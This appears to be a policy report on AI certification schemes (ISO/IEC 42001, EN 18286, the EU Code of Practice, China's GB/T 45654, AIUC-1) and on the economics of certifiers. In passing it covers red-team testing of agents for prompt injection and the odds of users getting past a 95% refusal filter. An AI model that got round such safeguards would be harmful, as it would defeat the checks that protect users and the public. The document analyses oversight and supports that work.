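# Can standardised technical certification make general-purpose AI safer?

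## What a certificate is and what it claims

In certification, an outside body attests in writing that a product, an organisation or a person meets a written standard. Familiar examples are the marks on boilers and helmets, and the certificates that large customers expect of their suppliers. Standards bodies and certifiers have now extended certification to artificial intelligence, including general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their own products. Some frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable of these models, already hold certificates. It is hard to tell whether certificates can make the models safer, because a genuine certificate may concern something other than the safety of the model.

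A technical standard is an agreed set of requirements or test methods. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish many of the best-known ones. Their vocabulary, *Conformity assessment* (2020), defines conformity assessment as the "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled", and a specified requirement as a "need or expectation that is stated". Neither definition mentions safety, so what a certificate shows depends on the requirement behind it. One standard may limit the lead in paint, while another may require only a documented procedure. ISO/IEC also warn that a statement of conformity does not by itself give a contractual or legal guarantee.

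### From the committee to the certificate

In January 2025, the frontier developer Anthropic announced that it had obtained a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing the development and use of AI (Anthropic, 2025). The process was typical. A joint committee of ISO and IEC wrote the standard. The ANSI National Accreditation Board, an American body, accredited the certifier, Schellman Compliance, which then issued the certificate.

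The members of such committees come from national standards bodies. ISO does not certify companies, so the people who know what a requirement was for do not decide whether a given firm meets it. The committees also revise standards slowly. The 2015 edition of ISO 9001, the quality management standard, remained current for eleven years, until the edition that ISO announced for September 2026. NSF's *ISO 9001:2026 Published on September 16, 2026* says certified firms should expect to have about three more years to switch.

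An accreditation body checks the certifier. For certifiers of management systems, it uses another standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1. The Philippine accreditation body, PAB, turned this standard into a list of questions in its *Assessment Checklist for ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 + ISO/IEC 17021-3:2017* (2021). Its questions include whether the certifier also sells advice on management systems, and whether any of its auditors have advised the client in the past two years. Others cover whether the certifier has insurance or reserves to cover its liabilities, whether it can demonstrate that financial pressure does not compromise its impartiality, and whether a competent evaluator has watched a new auditor at work.

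In many countries a certifier can do business without accreditation. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF), for years the world association of accreditation bodies, has not been quite consistent on how much that matters. Its *Self-Certification Is Not a Real Thing* (2017) called certificates from unaccredited certifiers "of questionable value", while its *Why Use Accredited Management Systems CB* (2021) allows that such certifiers may still be reputable. Buyers can check whether a supplier's certificate is accredited by using CertSearch, a public database recommended in ISO's *How to verify an accredited certification* that lists only accredited certificates. Since 1 January 2026 a single organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation, has done the work of the IAF and its counterpart for laboratories, according to the IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies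 International Accreditation Organisations* (2026).

The certifier examines the client in a fixed order, set out in *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 9* (2021) by IAS, an American accreditation body. After discussion with the client, the certifier sets the scope, meaning the sites, units and activities that the certificate will cover. In stage 1 the auditors read the client's documents and judge whether the client is ready for stage 2. In stage 2 they go on site to check whether the documented system is in operation and effective, by interviewing staff, watching processes and reading records. They look at samples, and their report must include a disclaimer saying so. They agree the dates with the client beforehand, and the client may object to a particular auditor.

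If the client fails to meet a requirement, the auditors record a nonconformity and the evidence for it. They must not suggest its cause or remedy, which the client has to work out. Someone who took no part in the audit then decides whether to grant the certificate. Before that decision, the client must have closed every major nonconformity, but needs only a plan for each minor one.

Certification runs in three-year cycles. Auditors make a surveillance visit at least once each calendar year, which need not cover the whole system, and carry out a recertification audit in the third year. They can also visit at short notice or unannounced, for instance to investigate a complaint. Patil reports in *AWS successfully completed its first surveillance audit for ISO 42001:2023* that Amazon Web Services passed a yearly visit with no findings, a year after obtaining its certificate for four AI services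 in November 2024. The announcement leaves out what the auditors sampled, so an outsider cannot tell whether the result reflects a sound system or a light inspection.

If the client no longer meets the requirements, or refuses an audit, the certifier must suspend the certificate. A suspension rarely lasts more than six months; if the problem remains, the certifier withdraws the certificate or narrows its scope. The procedure gives the certifier no power to fine the client or keep a product off the market. When auditors find an immediate and serious safety risk, their leader informs the client and the certifier and takes "appropriate action". IAS mentions no duty to tell a regulator, and says the exercise "is not a legal compliance audit".

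### Declarations and certificates

People use "certified" loosely for several different things. The weakest is a self-declaration, in which the maker vouches for its own work. For example, a toy manufacturer checks a toy against European rules, signs a statement and prints the CE mark on the box to show that the toy meets EU requirements. ICAEW's *Updates to EU Blue Guide* (2022) lists machinery, toys, gas appliances and drones among the goods that carry the mark. If the maker hires a consultant who acts for it and under its control, ISO/IEC still class the work as the maker's own.

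An outside body issues a product certificate after examining a particular product, such as one model of gas boiler, against specified requirements. A certificate for a person attests to their competence. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024) gives the example of restaurant staff with food-safety training, whom diners trust without having met them.

A management-system certificate covers an organisation's procedures. A food factory, for example, can obtain one under ISO 22000 for the way it controls hazards on its premises. IAF and ISO's *Expected Outcomes for Certification to ISO 22000* says customers should not conclude from the certificate that the factory will never have to recall a product, that its products are certified, or that anyone has verified its full compliance with the law. Under IAF and ISO's *Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification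 to ISO 9001*, which deals with quality management, customers may expect a certified firm to deliver consistently what they and the law require, but the standard sets requirements for the firm's system, "not for its products".

Anthropic's certificate is of this last kind. Anthropic described it as independent validation that the company has a comprehensive framework for identifying, assessing and mitigating risks, which is the sort of claim a management-system audit can support. The company also hoped the certificate would assure the public of its "strong commitment to AI safety", which is a stronger claim. Neither claim establishes that any particular Claude model is safe.

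### Harmonised standards and notified bodies

Most standards are voluntary and have no legal force, but the European Union gives some of them considerable legal force. Under its "New Approach", which the European Ombudsman dates to 1985, legislators write only the essential requirements into a product law and leave the technical detail to standards. The EU's 2024 AI Act follows the same method.

A standard written for this purpose is called a harmonised standard. *Standard Setting* (Pouget, Holtman and Emborg, 2022) describes how one is made. The European Commission sends a request to the European standards organisations, whose volunteer experts write a draft. National standards bodies comment on the draft and later vote on it, and the European organisations publish the result. The Commission then compares the standard with the law and, if satisfied, cites the standard in the EU's Official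 Journal. This process has run well behind schedule for AI.

Once a standard is cited, authorities and courts presume that a company following it meets the matching legal requirements. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this presumption of conformity puts the burden on public authorities to disprove conformity. A company may ignore the standard and rely on its own reading of the law, but it then has to show that it complies.

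One clause of the AI Act shows how much such a standard can decide. Providers of high-risk AI systems, the category with the strictest product rules, must reduce the remaining risk until it "is judged to be acceptable". The Act does not specify who judges this or how. Pouget and colleagues suggest that a standard could. In food safety, experts can set a numerical limit, such as a maximum number of parts of lead per million, and anyone with a laboratory can apply it. Pouget and colleagues doubt that AI will get similar limits soon, because the field is too varied and has no decades of experience to draw on. Standards for AI will probably have to rely on expert judgement instead, which outsiders will find much harder to check than the result of a lead test.

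For some products, EU law requires an assessment by a notified body and does not accept the maker's word alone. A notified body is an outside assessor that a national authority has designated and notified to the Commission and the other member states. ERA's *Notification* explains that the Commission keeps a public list of these bodies. The AI Act provides for both self-declaration and notified bodies. Where it requires a notified body, a product can carry the CE mark only if the assessment is positive, according to Kuch and Kirmes's *AI Certification*. A positive assessment is therefore in effect a licence to sell, unlike a voluntary ISO 9001 certificate.

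General-purpose models fall mostly outside this system. The harmonised standards now in preparation cover high-risk systems, while developers of general-purpose models have a voluntary code of practice, which carries no presumption of conformity. The Commission could request further standards later. Its proposed reform of October 2026 would also loosen the system somewhat by letting companies use interim outputs of the standards bodies to support a claim of conformity, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026).

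### Why general-purpose AI is an awkward product

ISO/IEC define validation as confirming that a claim is plausible "for a specific intended use or application". An assessor knows what a boiler is for, but a general-purpose model has no single intended use. The same model drafts contracts, writes software and answers questions about medicines, and an error rate that is harmless in one task may be dangerous in another. A certifier can pick one use and test for it, but the certificate then covers only that use.

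Developers can also change a model after release by retraining it, rewriting its standing instructions or connecting it to new tools, and any of these can alter how it behaves. Mason Hayes & Curran's *The 2022 Blue Guide* mentions a three-point test in EU product guidance for deciding when a software change has substantially modified a product. Such a test is workable when changes are occasional and their effects are foreseeable. If a developer updates a model every few weeks, the certifier would have to reassess it constantly, or the certificate would apply to a version no longer in use.

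Suppose a hospital buys a triage tool from a start-up that rents the underlying model from a frontier developer and runs it on a cloud company's servers. All three suppliers could hold valid certificates for their own parts without anyone having examined the combined system. The Schwartz Reisman Institute found no well-developed scheme for determining which supplier is responsible for what, or which one an auditor should ask for proof of a given claim.

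Kuch and Kirmes, who work for Germany's national accreditation body, are more hopeful. They argue that the existing rules already work for complicated products such as medical electronics, and that AI needs no new type of certification, only specific schemes and agreed measures, such as a threshold at which a model counts as robust. Yet they accept that assessors cannot yet measure some technical properties of complex models and must assess them indirectly through the developer's management system, which they call "the only trust anchor available". This argument is weaker than it sounds, because a good management system is worth having when nobody can measure the product but does not supply the missing measurement. Their employer's role is also relevant, since it accredits the certifiers who would do the work.

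### Meaningful safety management

If certificates for frontier developers will mostly be about management, it matters what good management would consist of. Safety management is meaningful when four things hold, and an outsider with enough access can check each of them:

- The developer finds hazards. It searches for dangerous abilities and behaviour before release, and later incidents seldom turn up a danger that it had never considered.
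- The safeguards work. People who did not design them have tried to break them, and there is a record of how often they succeeded.
- Someone can stop a release. A named person or committee has that authority, and the product side of the company cannot overrule it.
- Failures lead to correction. After an incident the developer traces the cause, changes something, and checks that the same failure does not come back.

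An ordinary management-system audit comes closest to the fourth. The certifier must require the client to analyse the cause of every nonconformity and must verify the correction, although IAS notes that it may do so from documents the client provides. The audit is much weaker on safeguards. Stage 2 assesses effectiveness largely against the client's own objectives, so a developer with modest objectives could pass easily. An auditor also cannot tell from interviews and records whether users can get around a model's restrictions by prompting it.

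### How a certificate could improve safety

Certification can make AI safer most directly by changing what the certified company does. The prospect of an audit may lead a developer to write down who can halt a release, or to fix a fault it would otherwise have left alone. A lower accident rate among certified firms is not enough to show such an effect, because careful firms may be the ones that apply (a selection effect). A firm may also pass the audit and carry on as before, keeping the certified procedures only on paper, which researchers call decoupling.

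A certificate could also help buyers choose, even if certified firms change nothing, as long as careful developers obtain it more easily than careless ones and customers then buy from the careful developers. IAF and ISO note that companies and public authorities rely on ISO 9001 to select suppliers and to decide who may tender for contracts. But the Schwartz Reisman Institute warns that buyers will not be able to compare AI certificates unless governments first settle what certification is meant to achieve. Buyers also will not necessarily reward safety if the people a model could harm are mostly not its customers.

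Finally, a certificate could make the law easier to enforce. A regulator will struggle to prove that a company has broken a duty to keep risk "acceptable", but it can quickly establish that the company lacks a certificate the law requires. However, the presumption of conformity can make enforcement harder, because once a company follows the cited standard, the regulator has to show that it is breaking the law anyway. If the standard is weak, the regulator may be worse off than with the vague duty alone.

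## What current AI certification schemes require

Five texts matter most for general-purpose AI: ISO/IEC 42001, the European standard EN 18286, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, China's GB/T 45654, and AIUC-1, a private American standard for AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks by operating other software). Only ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 lead to a certificate in the ordinary sense. EN 18286 supports a legal declaration, the code of practice a commitment to a regulator, and GB/T 45654 a government filing, but all three also set out what a developer has to show.

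### ISO/IEC 42001 and the rules for its certifiers

ISO/IEC 42001 dates from December 2023 and applies to any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI. The organisation first decides which of its activities its AI management system will cover. It adopts an AI policy, assigns responsibilities and sets its own criteria for which risks are acceptable. It then assesses its risks against those criteria, chooses how to treat them, and separately assesses how its AI systems could affect people and society. It also conducts internal audits and management reviews at planned intervals.

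An annex lists 38 controls, covering areas such as data quality, documentation and the reporting of concerns by staff. The organisation compares its own measures with this list in a "statement of applicability", where it must justify any control it leaves out. One control requires the developer to define and document how it verifies and validates its AI systems, and to specify criteria for doing so. The standard prescribes no particular test and no minimum score. An auditor can record a nonconformity if a developer ignores a limit it has set, but has much weaker grounds for doing so if the limit merely seems too lax.

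*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) says that a certificate under the standard does not automatically mean compliance with the EU's AI Act.

A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, followed in 2025. It adds to the general rules for certifiers in ISO/IEC 17021-1, mainly on what auditors must know about AI and how much time a certifier must allow for an audit. Better-qualified auditors should be quicker to notice a risk assessment that makes no technical sense, but they still have to judge the client against criteria that the client wrote.

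The scope of the certificate also matters, particularly where one company sells another's model. Anthropic's certificate covers its own management system. Amazon's covers four services, one of which is Amazon Bedrock, where customers can use models from several developers, including Anthropic. Microsoft announced in 2025 that it had obtained a certificate for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant built largely on OpenAI's models. Amazon's and Microsoft's certificates concern how those companies manage their services, so a buyer cannot infer from them that anyone audited the training of the underlying models.

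### EN 18286, the European quality-management standard

EN 18286 is the first standard written to support the AI Act. According to the tracking service Digital Policy Alert, the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission published its decision in the Official Journal. The standard is ready well before the duties it supports take effect. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the rules for certain high-risk systems to December 2027 and those for high-risk systems inside regulated products to August 2028.

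StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* describes the published standard as "primarily intended" for organisations that put high-risk AI systems on the market or into service. This leaves out most of what a frontier developer does. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) explains that the Act regulates AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. Under the Act, a company that builds a recruitment tool on a large language model needs a quality-management system, but the company that trained the model does not need one if it sells only access to the model.

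The draft that went out for comment in October 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), gives a detailed picture of what an assessor would look for. The provider (the Act's word for a company that puts an AI system on the market) must:

- identify the legal requirements that apply to each system and write a strategy for meeting them;
- give a specific role the responsibility for approving risk controls;
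- define the system's intended purpose, and test the system against it and against foreseeable misuse;
- keep monitoring the system after release;
- report serious incidents to the authorities within two days if they involve critical infrastructure, ten days if someone has died, and 15 days otherwise.

Much of this resembles ISO/IEC 42001. The drafters adapted several of its clauses and copied the one on documenting nonconformities word for word. They changed the meaning of quality, which under ISO 9001 includes customers' expectations. In the draft, it means only that the AI system fulfils the regulatory requirements, including those that protect health, safety and fundamental rights.

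The draft has stricter testing requirements than ISO/IEC 42001. The provider must keep the evidence from testing, and test plans must include "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for accepting the results, but the provider chooses the limits. When a system changes, the provider must check that the risks remain acceptable "as determined by the provider's AI risk management system".

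The draft covers that risk management system in a single short clause. The provider must maintain one and aim at a high level of protection, and may use all or part of a companion standard, prEN 18228. Under an annex, the presumption of conformity on this point applies only if the provider's risk management system complies with the Act's article on risk management. A provider can therefore follow the quality standard in full and still not have settled what level of risk is acceptable. The companion standard might settle more of this question, but it was still a draft out for comment in May 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *AI Risk Management*, 2026, title page).

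A standard's wording also determines what an assessor can insist on. "Shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "can" a possibility. Under the draft, a provider "should" consider consulting people whose fundamental rights the system may affect, and "can" set up a channel for staff to report concerns, so an assessor could not fail a provider for doing neither. ISO/IEC 42001 includes the same reporting channel among its controls, which makes the voluntary standard more demanding than the draft on this point.

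The draft could still affect frontier developers through their customers. A provider must set criteria for selecting outside suppliers, taking into account their record of reliability, and must keep supplied components under the control of its own quality system. A start-up that builds a hospital triage tool on someone else's model would have to ask that developer for evidence. The draft does not require the developer to respond, so whether the start-up gets any evidence would depend on its bargaining power.

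### The EU Code of Practice

The EU has no harmonised standard for the most capable models, which the Act calls general-purpose models with systemic risk, so the Safety and Security chapter of its voluntary Code of Practice is used instead. Developers that sign the Code commit to a sequence of steps, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) summarises each measure.

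The developer first writes a framework, which must define the points at which it will evaluate a model, the tiers into which it sorts risks, and the safeguards planned for each tier. The framework must also forecast when the developer's models will pass the highest tier they have reached so far. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, receives an unredacted copy within five business days after the framework is confirmed. The developer must review the framework at least once a year.

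For each model, the developer then identifies the risks. Four are compulsory: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; offensive cyber capabilities; and harmful manipulation. The developer must run state-of-the-art evaluations, which may include adversarial testing and experiments on how much the model helps people carry out a dangerous task. It must also estimate how likely the harm is and how severe it could be.

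The developer must then decide whether the risks are acceptable, and here the Code goes further than either of the management standards. The developer's tiers must be measurable, and they must include at least one that its models have not yet reached. It must apply them with a safety margin that allows for abilities that emerge after the assessment, tests that failed to draw out what the model can do, and safeguards that users might bypass. It may go ahead with development or release only if it finds the risks acceptable. If they are not, or may soon not be, it must act, for instance by adding safeguards, restricting use or withdrawing the model. Before release, it sends the AI Office a report on the model that includes the risk analysis and any outside evaluations.

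Under the Code, after releasing a model, developers are also to give enough independent evaluators free access to its most advanced versions, including versions with few safeguards. They must not retaliate against evaluators who test and publish in good faith. An appendix also asks for independent evaluation before release, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for developers that search for a qualified evaluator and find none.

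Commitment 8 covers who inside the company does all this. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities that a developer must assign: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The people who hold them need staff, money, information and computing power. The report includes a detailed checklist because it finds that the rule on allocating responsibilities most needs clarification. An assessor can use the checklist to establish that somebody holds each role, but it is harder to tell from an organisation chart whether that person would prevail in a disagreement with the product team in the week of a launch.

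The main weakness of the Code is that it lets each developer set its own tiers and sets no numerical limits itself. Developers must justify their tiers, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to request information, obtain access to a model or order a recall under the Act.

### GB/T 45654 in China

China's GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025, sets basic security requirements for generative AI services, including numerical ones. The T marks it as a recommended standard, but its link to mandatory filing gives it force. Under rules from 2023, a provider whose public service could influence opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China. The standard provides the criteria for that assessment.

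The numbers come from TC260-003, a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024. The national standard builds on this document. For training data, the provider must check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items by hand and find at least 96% of them acceptable. It must also screen at least 10% of the data with keywords and classifiers, and at least 98% of that sample must pass.

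For the model's answers the provider needs three sets of questions:

- At least 2,000 questions cover 31 listed risks. The assessor draws at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
- At least 500 questions are ones the model should refuse. In a sample of 300 or more, it must refuse at least 95%.
- At least 500 questions are ones the model should answer. In a sample of 300 or more, it may refuse no more than 5%.

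The last set stops a provider from passing the second set with a model that refuses nearly everything. The provider can do the assessment itself or hire an outside body to do it, and must repeat it after important updates to the model. The authorities review the results and can test the service themselves before they accept the filing.

These requirements are much easier to check than a judgement that risk is "acceptable", but they cover rather different hazards from the EU Code. The 31 risks fall into five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, infringement of other people's rights, and unreliability in sensitive services such as medical information. None of the groups is specifically about helping someone make a weapon.

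The pass marks are also low if a single bad answer can do serious harm. A model may give 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions and still pass. With a refusal rate of 95%, one forbidden request in 20 gets through. If attempts were independent, a user who tried 20 times would have about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95²⁰). Real attempts are not independent, and a determined user will rephrase the question rather than just repeat it, so the true figure could be lower or higher. This may be tolerable for insults or political slogans, but it would not be for instructions on building a weapon.

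### AIUC-1 and SOC 2

AIUC-1 is a standard from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that ties certification to insurance. According to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, whose author belongs to the consortium behind the standard, AIUC-1 includes more than 50 safeguards in six domains, with third-party tests every quarter and certification every year.

According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, the applicant first compares its agent with the standard, and AIUC's own team then helps to close the gaps. Next, AIUC tests the working system with realistic attacks, looking for invented facts, data leaks, unsafe tool use, harmful outputs, and prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack the agent). An auditor then examines the evidence and decides whether the agent conforms. The British certifier BSI, in *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, describes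 its part as an audit of governance, policies, processes and operational controls. The podcast episode *AIUC-1*, with AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani and an auditor from Schellman, describes the technical part as thousands of simulated attacks, which an agent either passes or fails.

AIUC's scheme involves far more testing than an ISO/IEC 42001 audit requires, but it has weak points. The ISO rules bar an auditor from even suggesting a remedy for a fault, whereas AIUC helps the client repair the agent and then tests the repair. AIUC also accredits the auditors, and the client chooses one of them. AIUC's standard does not define "AI agent", so the client decides what to submit, including which tools and data connections are in scope.

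Many business customers already ask suppliers for a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant gives an opinion on a company's security controls and, if the company wishes, on other controls such as those for confidentiality and privacy. The American accountants' institute AICPA and AIUC now offer this report together with AIUC's assessment of AI agents. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the pairing promising because it combines established assurance practices with technical tests that assessors repeat each quarter. She heads Schellman, which sells such assessments and issued Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. She also warns that better methods do not make up for assessors who lack expertise or independence. The pairing leaves a further gap for frontier developers because it covers the company's controls and a particular agent, but the model inside that agent may also be used in thousands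 of other products.

### The schemes side by side

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 (October 2025 draft) | EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | GB/T 45654 | AIUC-1 with SOC 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Object assessed** | An organisation's AI management system | Quality system of a provider of high-risk AI | A developer's risk framework and each of its most capable models | A generative AI service, its data and its answers | An AI agent and the company's controls |
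| **Tests of the model itself** | Developer chooses them | Provider must test each AI system against its own plan | Developer must run state-of-the-art evaluations | Fixed types of question, in minimum numbers | Simulated attacks on the working agent |
| **Numerical pass marks** | None | Provider sets its own limits | Developer sets measurable risk tiers | 90% acceptable answers; at least 95% and at most 5% refusals | Pass or fail on the attacks |
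| **Who assesses** | Accredited certifier | Provider, or a notified body for some products | Developer, with outside evaluators; AI Office supervises | Provider or a hired body, then the authorities | AIUC tests; an auditor checks controls; an accountant writes the SOC 2 report |
| **Frequency** | Yearly visits, full audit every three years | Continuous monitoring, reviews at planned intervals | Before release, after major changes; framework yearly | Before filing and after important updates | Tests quarterly, certificate yearly |
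| **Penalty for failure** | Loss of the certificate | Loss of the presumption of conformity; the Act's sanctions where it applies | None in the Code; recall possible under the Act | No filing, so no lawful public launch | No certificate |

### A complete process and a dangerous model

Suppose a developer has finished a model that can guide someone with little training through an attack on a hospital's computer network. The developer identified this risk, tested for it and added a filter that blocks 95% of such requests. Its managers discussed the results and wrongly decided that the remaining risk was acceptable, but they recorded their decision and the paperwork is complete.

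The developer would probably obtain its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, because the auditor would find risk criteria, a risk assessment, a risk treatment and a signature. EN 18286 would not apply to the model on its own. If the developer also sold a high-risk system built on the model, the test results would meet the limits that the developer itself had set, and an authority that objected would have to rely on the EU AI Act's general duty to reduce risk.

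AIUC's tests for harmful outputs might well expose the problem in an agent based on the model. The developer could then repair the agent, sell it without the certificate, or submit a different agent instead, but none of these steps would take the model off the market.

In China, the outcome would depend on which questions were used in the test. A filter that stops 95% of forbidden requests just meets the required refusal rate, and a question bank built around the 31 listed risks might contain few questions about hacking. The authorities could still find the weakness in their own tests and refuse the filing, which would prevent a lawful public launch.

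The EU Code is the most likely to stop the release, because it makes release depend on the level of risk. If the developer's own risk tiers require stronger protection for this capability, the developer has promised not to proceed without it. If the tiers are lenient, the Code does not automatically stop the release, but the developer must explain to the AI Office why its safety margin is wide enough for a filter that lets one request in 20 through. The Office can then dispute a specific claim, and it has legal powers if the explanation is poor. A developer that has not signed the Code can choose another way to comply with the Act, so the Office would first have to work out the developer's argument.

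### Durable procedures and acceptable risk

Defenders of process standards make a good case that these standards stay useful for longer. Tests written into a standard today would be out of date long before its next revision, while a requirement to look for new hazards can cover dangers that nobody on the committee foresaw. Process standards also give outsiders something to inspect. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) argues that EN 18286 translates legal requirements "into practical processes which can be verified", and that this protects consumers better. The European consumer body ANEC helped to write the standard.

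There is some evidence, from a very small system, that structured assessment leads to improvements. Autischer and colleagues rebuilt a model from an interactive art installation that recognises emotions in faces, and assessed it using a catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer. The first round showed that the data held too little information on race and age to judge whether the model was fair. Technical tests then found further faults in the documentation, the test procedures and the consistency of the model's performance, which the team corrected before a second assessment. They conclude that testing reveals reliability problems that an assessor working from documents alone could miss. They assessed their own work, on only two of the catalogue's six dimensions, so their results are weak evidence about outside audits of frontier developers, but they do suggest that an assessment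 is more useful when it requires running the model.

The objection to process standards is that a developer can meet every requirement and still accept too much risk. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the University of California, Berkeley, addresses this by telling developers to set thresholds for unacceptable risk and check them whenever they decide whether to continue with a model. It cites the American standards agency NIST, which recommends stopping development and deployment where catastrophic risks are present, until the developer can manage them sufficiently. The guide is voluntary, and it too lets developers set their own thresholds.

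The argument from durability does not really answer this objection. It is a reason not to fix a particular test, but a limit on acceptable risk can stay the same while tests change. Food law, for example, can keep the same limit on lead while laboratories replace their instruments. A public authority could likewise set a limit on the risk from a model and leave the choice of evaluations open. In practice, however, evaluations of frontier models do not yet produce risk estimates reliable enough to compare with such a limit. Until they do, the Code's approach of measurable tiers, a safety margin and a regulator who can challenge both is more demanding than a management certificate, though the developer still makes the first and most important choice.

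## Economic theory of certifiers and their clients

A company that wants a certificate usually chooses the certifier and pays its fee. Economists have studied such arrangements since the 1970s and have worked out when a certificate informs buyers and when it makes firms behave more safely. Their models deal with used cars, job applicants and credit ratings, so how well they apply to AI depends on whether their assumptions hold there.

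### Hidden quality and costly signals

Sellers often know much more about their goods than buyers do. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) uses second-hand cars to show how this can destroy a market. In its example, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so every car ought to change hands. But at a price of 1, only the owners of cars of quality 1 or less will sell. The average car on offer then has a quality of 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer, so buyers refuse to pay 1. The same thing happens at every other price, and nobody trades.

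AI developers could face a milder version of the problem Akerlof described. If customers cannot see how thoroughly a developer has tested its model, they will not pay extra for testing, and a developer that skips it can charge less. Akerlof mentions guarantees, brand names and licences as remedies. A brand name works because disappointed customers can stop buying, but they first have to find out that something was wrong. *AI Certification: Advancing Ethical Practice by Reducing Information Asymmetries* (Cihon et al., 2021) points out that outsiders can detect some faults, such as bias, by observing a system many times, but they need inside information to find out how extensively the developer tested it. A certifier with access to the company can check this.

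Certification still fails if careless firms obtain the certificate as easily as careful ones. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, derived the condition for job applicants who use schooling to signal their ability. An employer pays 2 to anyone who has reached a level of schooling y\* and 1 to everyone else. Reaching that level costs the less able applicants y\* and the abler ones only y\*/2. Schooling separates the two groups if

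y\*/2 < 1 < y\*

because the extra pay of 1 then covers the cost for abler applicants but not for the others. For a certificate, the condition is that its commercial value must exceed what it costs a safe firm to obtain and fall short of what it costs an unsafe one. The cost includes the fee, the preparation, and any further attempts after a failure.

A management-system certificate may well fail this condition. Writing policies and holding reviews costs a careless developer about as much as a careful one, and costs least for a company that already has a large compliance department. Spence notes that a characteristic can signal fitness for some jobs and not for others, and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may likewise be a better signal of orderly administration than of a safe model. A test that unsafe models usually fail would better distinguish careful developers from careless ones.

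In Spence's example, schooling sorts the applicants without making anyone more productive. Raising the schooling threshold y\* from 1.1 to 1.9 gives the employer no new information, since the two groups already behave differently, but it raises the cost of the signal for the abler applicants. A longer, more expensive audit is therefore not necessarily more informative.

### Why a certifier might be honest

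*Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) examines what a profit-seeking certifier without competitors would choose to disclose. In the markets it studies, the certifier discloses only whether quality is above some minimal standard, and it can still keep a large share of the gains. Buyers assume the worst of a firm without a certificate, so even good firms pay for one, and the certifier does not need to rank those that pass. Competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure.

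Pass/fail labels are common. According to *Coarse Grades*, certifiers such as Underwriters Laboratories, which certifies electrical and fire safety, typically keep the exact test results confidential. If AI certifiers do the same, customers will not know whether a model barely passed. *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* (Albano and Lizzeri, 2001) nevertheless finds that a certifier gives sellers more reason to improve quality, though less than they would have if buyers were fully informed.

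A certifier may also lie. *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* (Strausz, 2004) models a certifier that meets a new producer in each round and can either test the product honestly for a fee or take a bribe to give it the top grade. Buyers learn the true quality once they have used the product, and they never again trust a certifier that has lied. The certifier therefore weighs one bribe against all its future fees. If testing costs nothing and the certifier gets the full value of the bribe, honest certification is possible in the model only if the certifier values a profit next round at about 85% or more of the same profit today.

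Whether the certifier refuses the bribe then depends heavily on how long a round lasts. With one-year rounds, a certifier that discounts the future at 10% a year values the next round's profit at 91% of this round's, which is enough to make it refuse. If buyers took five years to learn the truth and each round lasted that long, the figure would be 62%, and the certifier would take the bribe. Reputation works fairly well for products whose faults show up quickly, but a dangerous ability in an AI model may stay hidden for years.

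Bribes can take forms other than cash. Strausz cites the auditor Andersen, which allegedly obtained lucrative side business from Enron in return for approving its accounts. He also cites a German laboratory that carried out 40,000 dubious tests for mad cow disease, mainly to save money. The government had to recall the meat of 26,000 cattle.

Strausz concludes that honest certification needs high fees and works best when one certifier does all the certifying, because that certifier has the most to lose. This is hard to reconcile with the hope that competition will bring fuller disclosure. He also suggests that the American law separating auditing from consulting could make auditors less honest by reducing their future income. But consulting income works as a bribe if the client can withdraw it after an unfavourable audit. The same risk may arise at AIUC, which helps clients to repair their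 agents before testing them.

Pollrich and Wagner argue in *Informational Opacity and Honest Certification* that a certifier is less open to capture if it discloses less precise information, because this limits the bribes it can obtain. The drawback is that customers know less about the product.

### Shopping for a certificate

Credit ratings show what can happen when the client pays and can go elsewhere. In *The Credit Ratings Game* (2010), Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro built a model of the rating agencies after many highly rated securities collapsed in 2007 and 2008. In their model, agencies can understate risk to win business, issuers can buy only the most favourable ratings, and some investors take the ratings at face value. Because issuers shop around, two competing agencies serve investors worse than a single agency with the same rating policy. Agencies are also more likely to understate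 risk during a boom.

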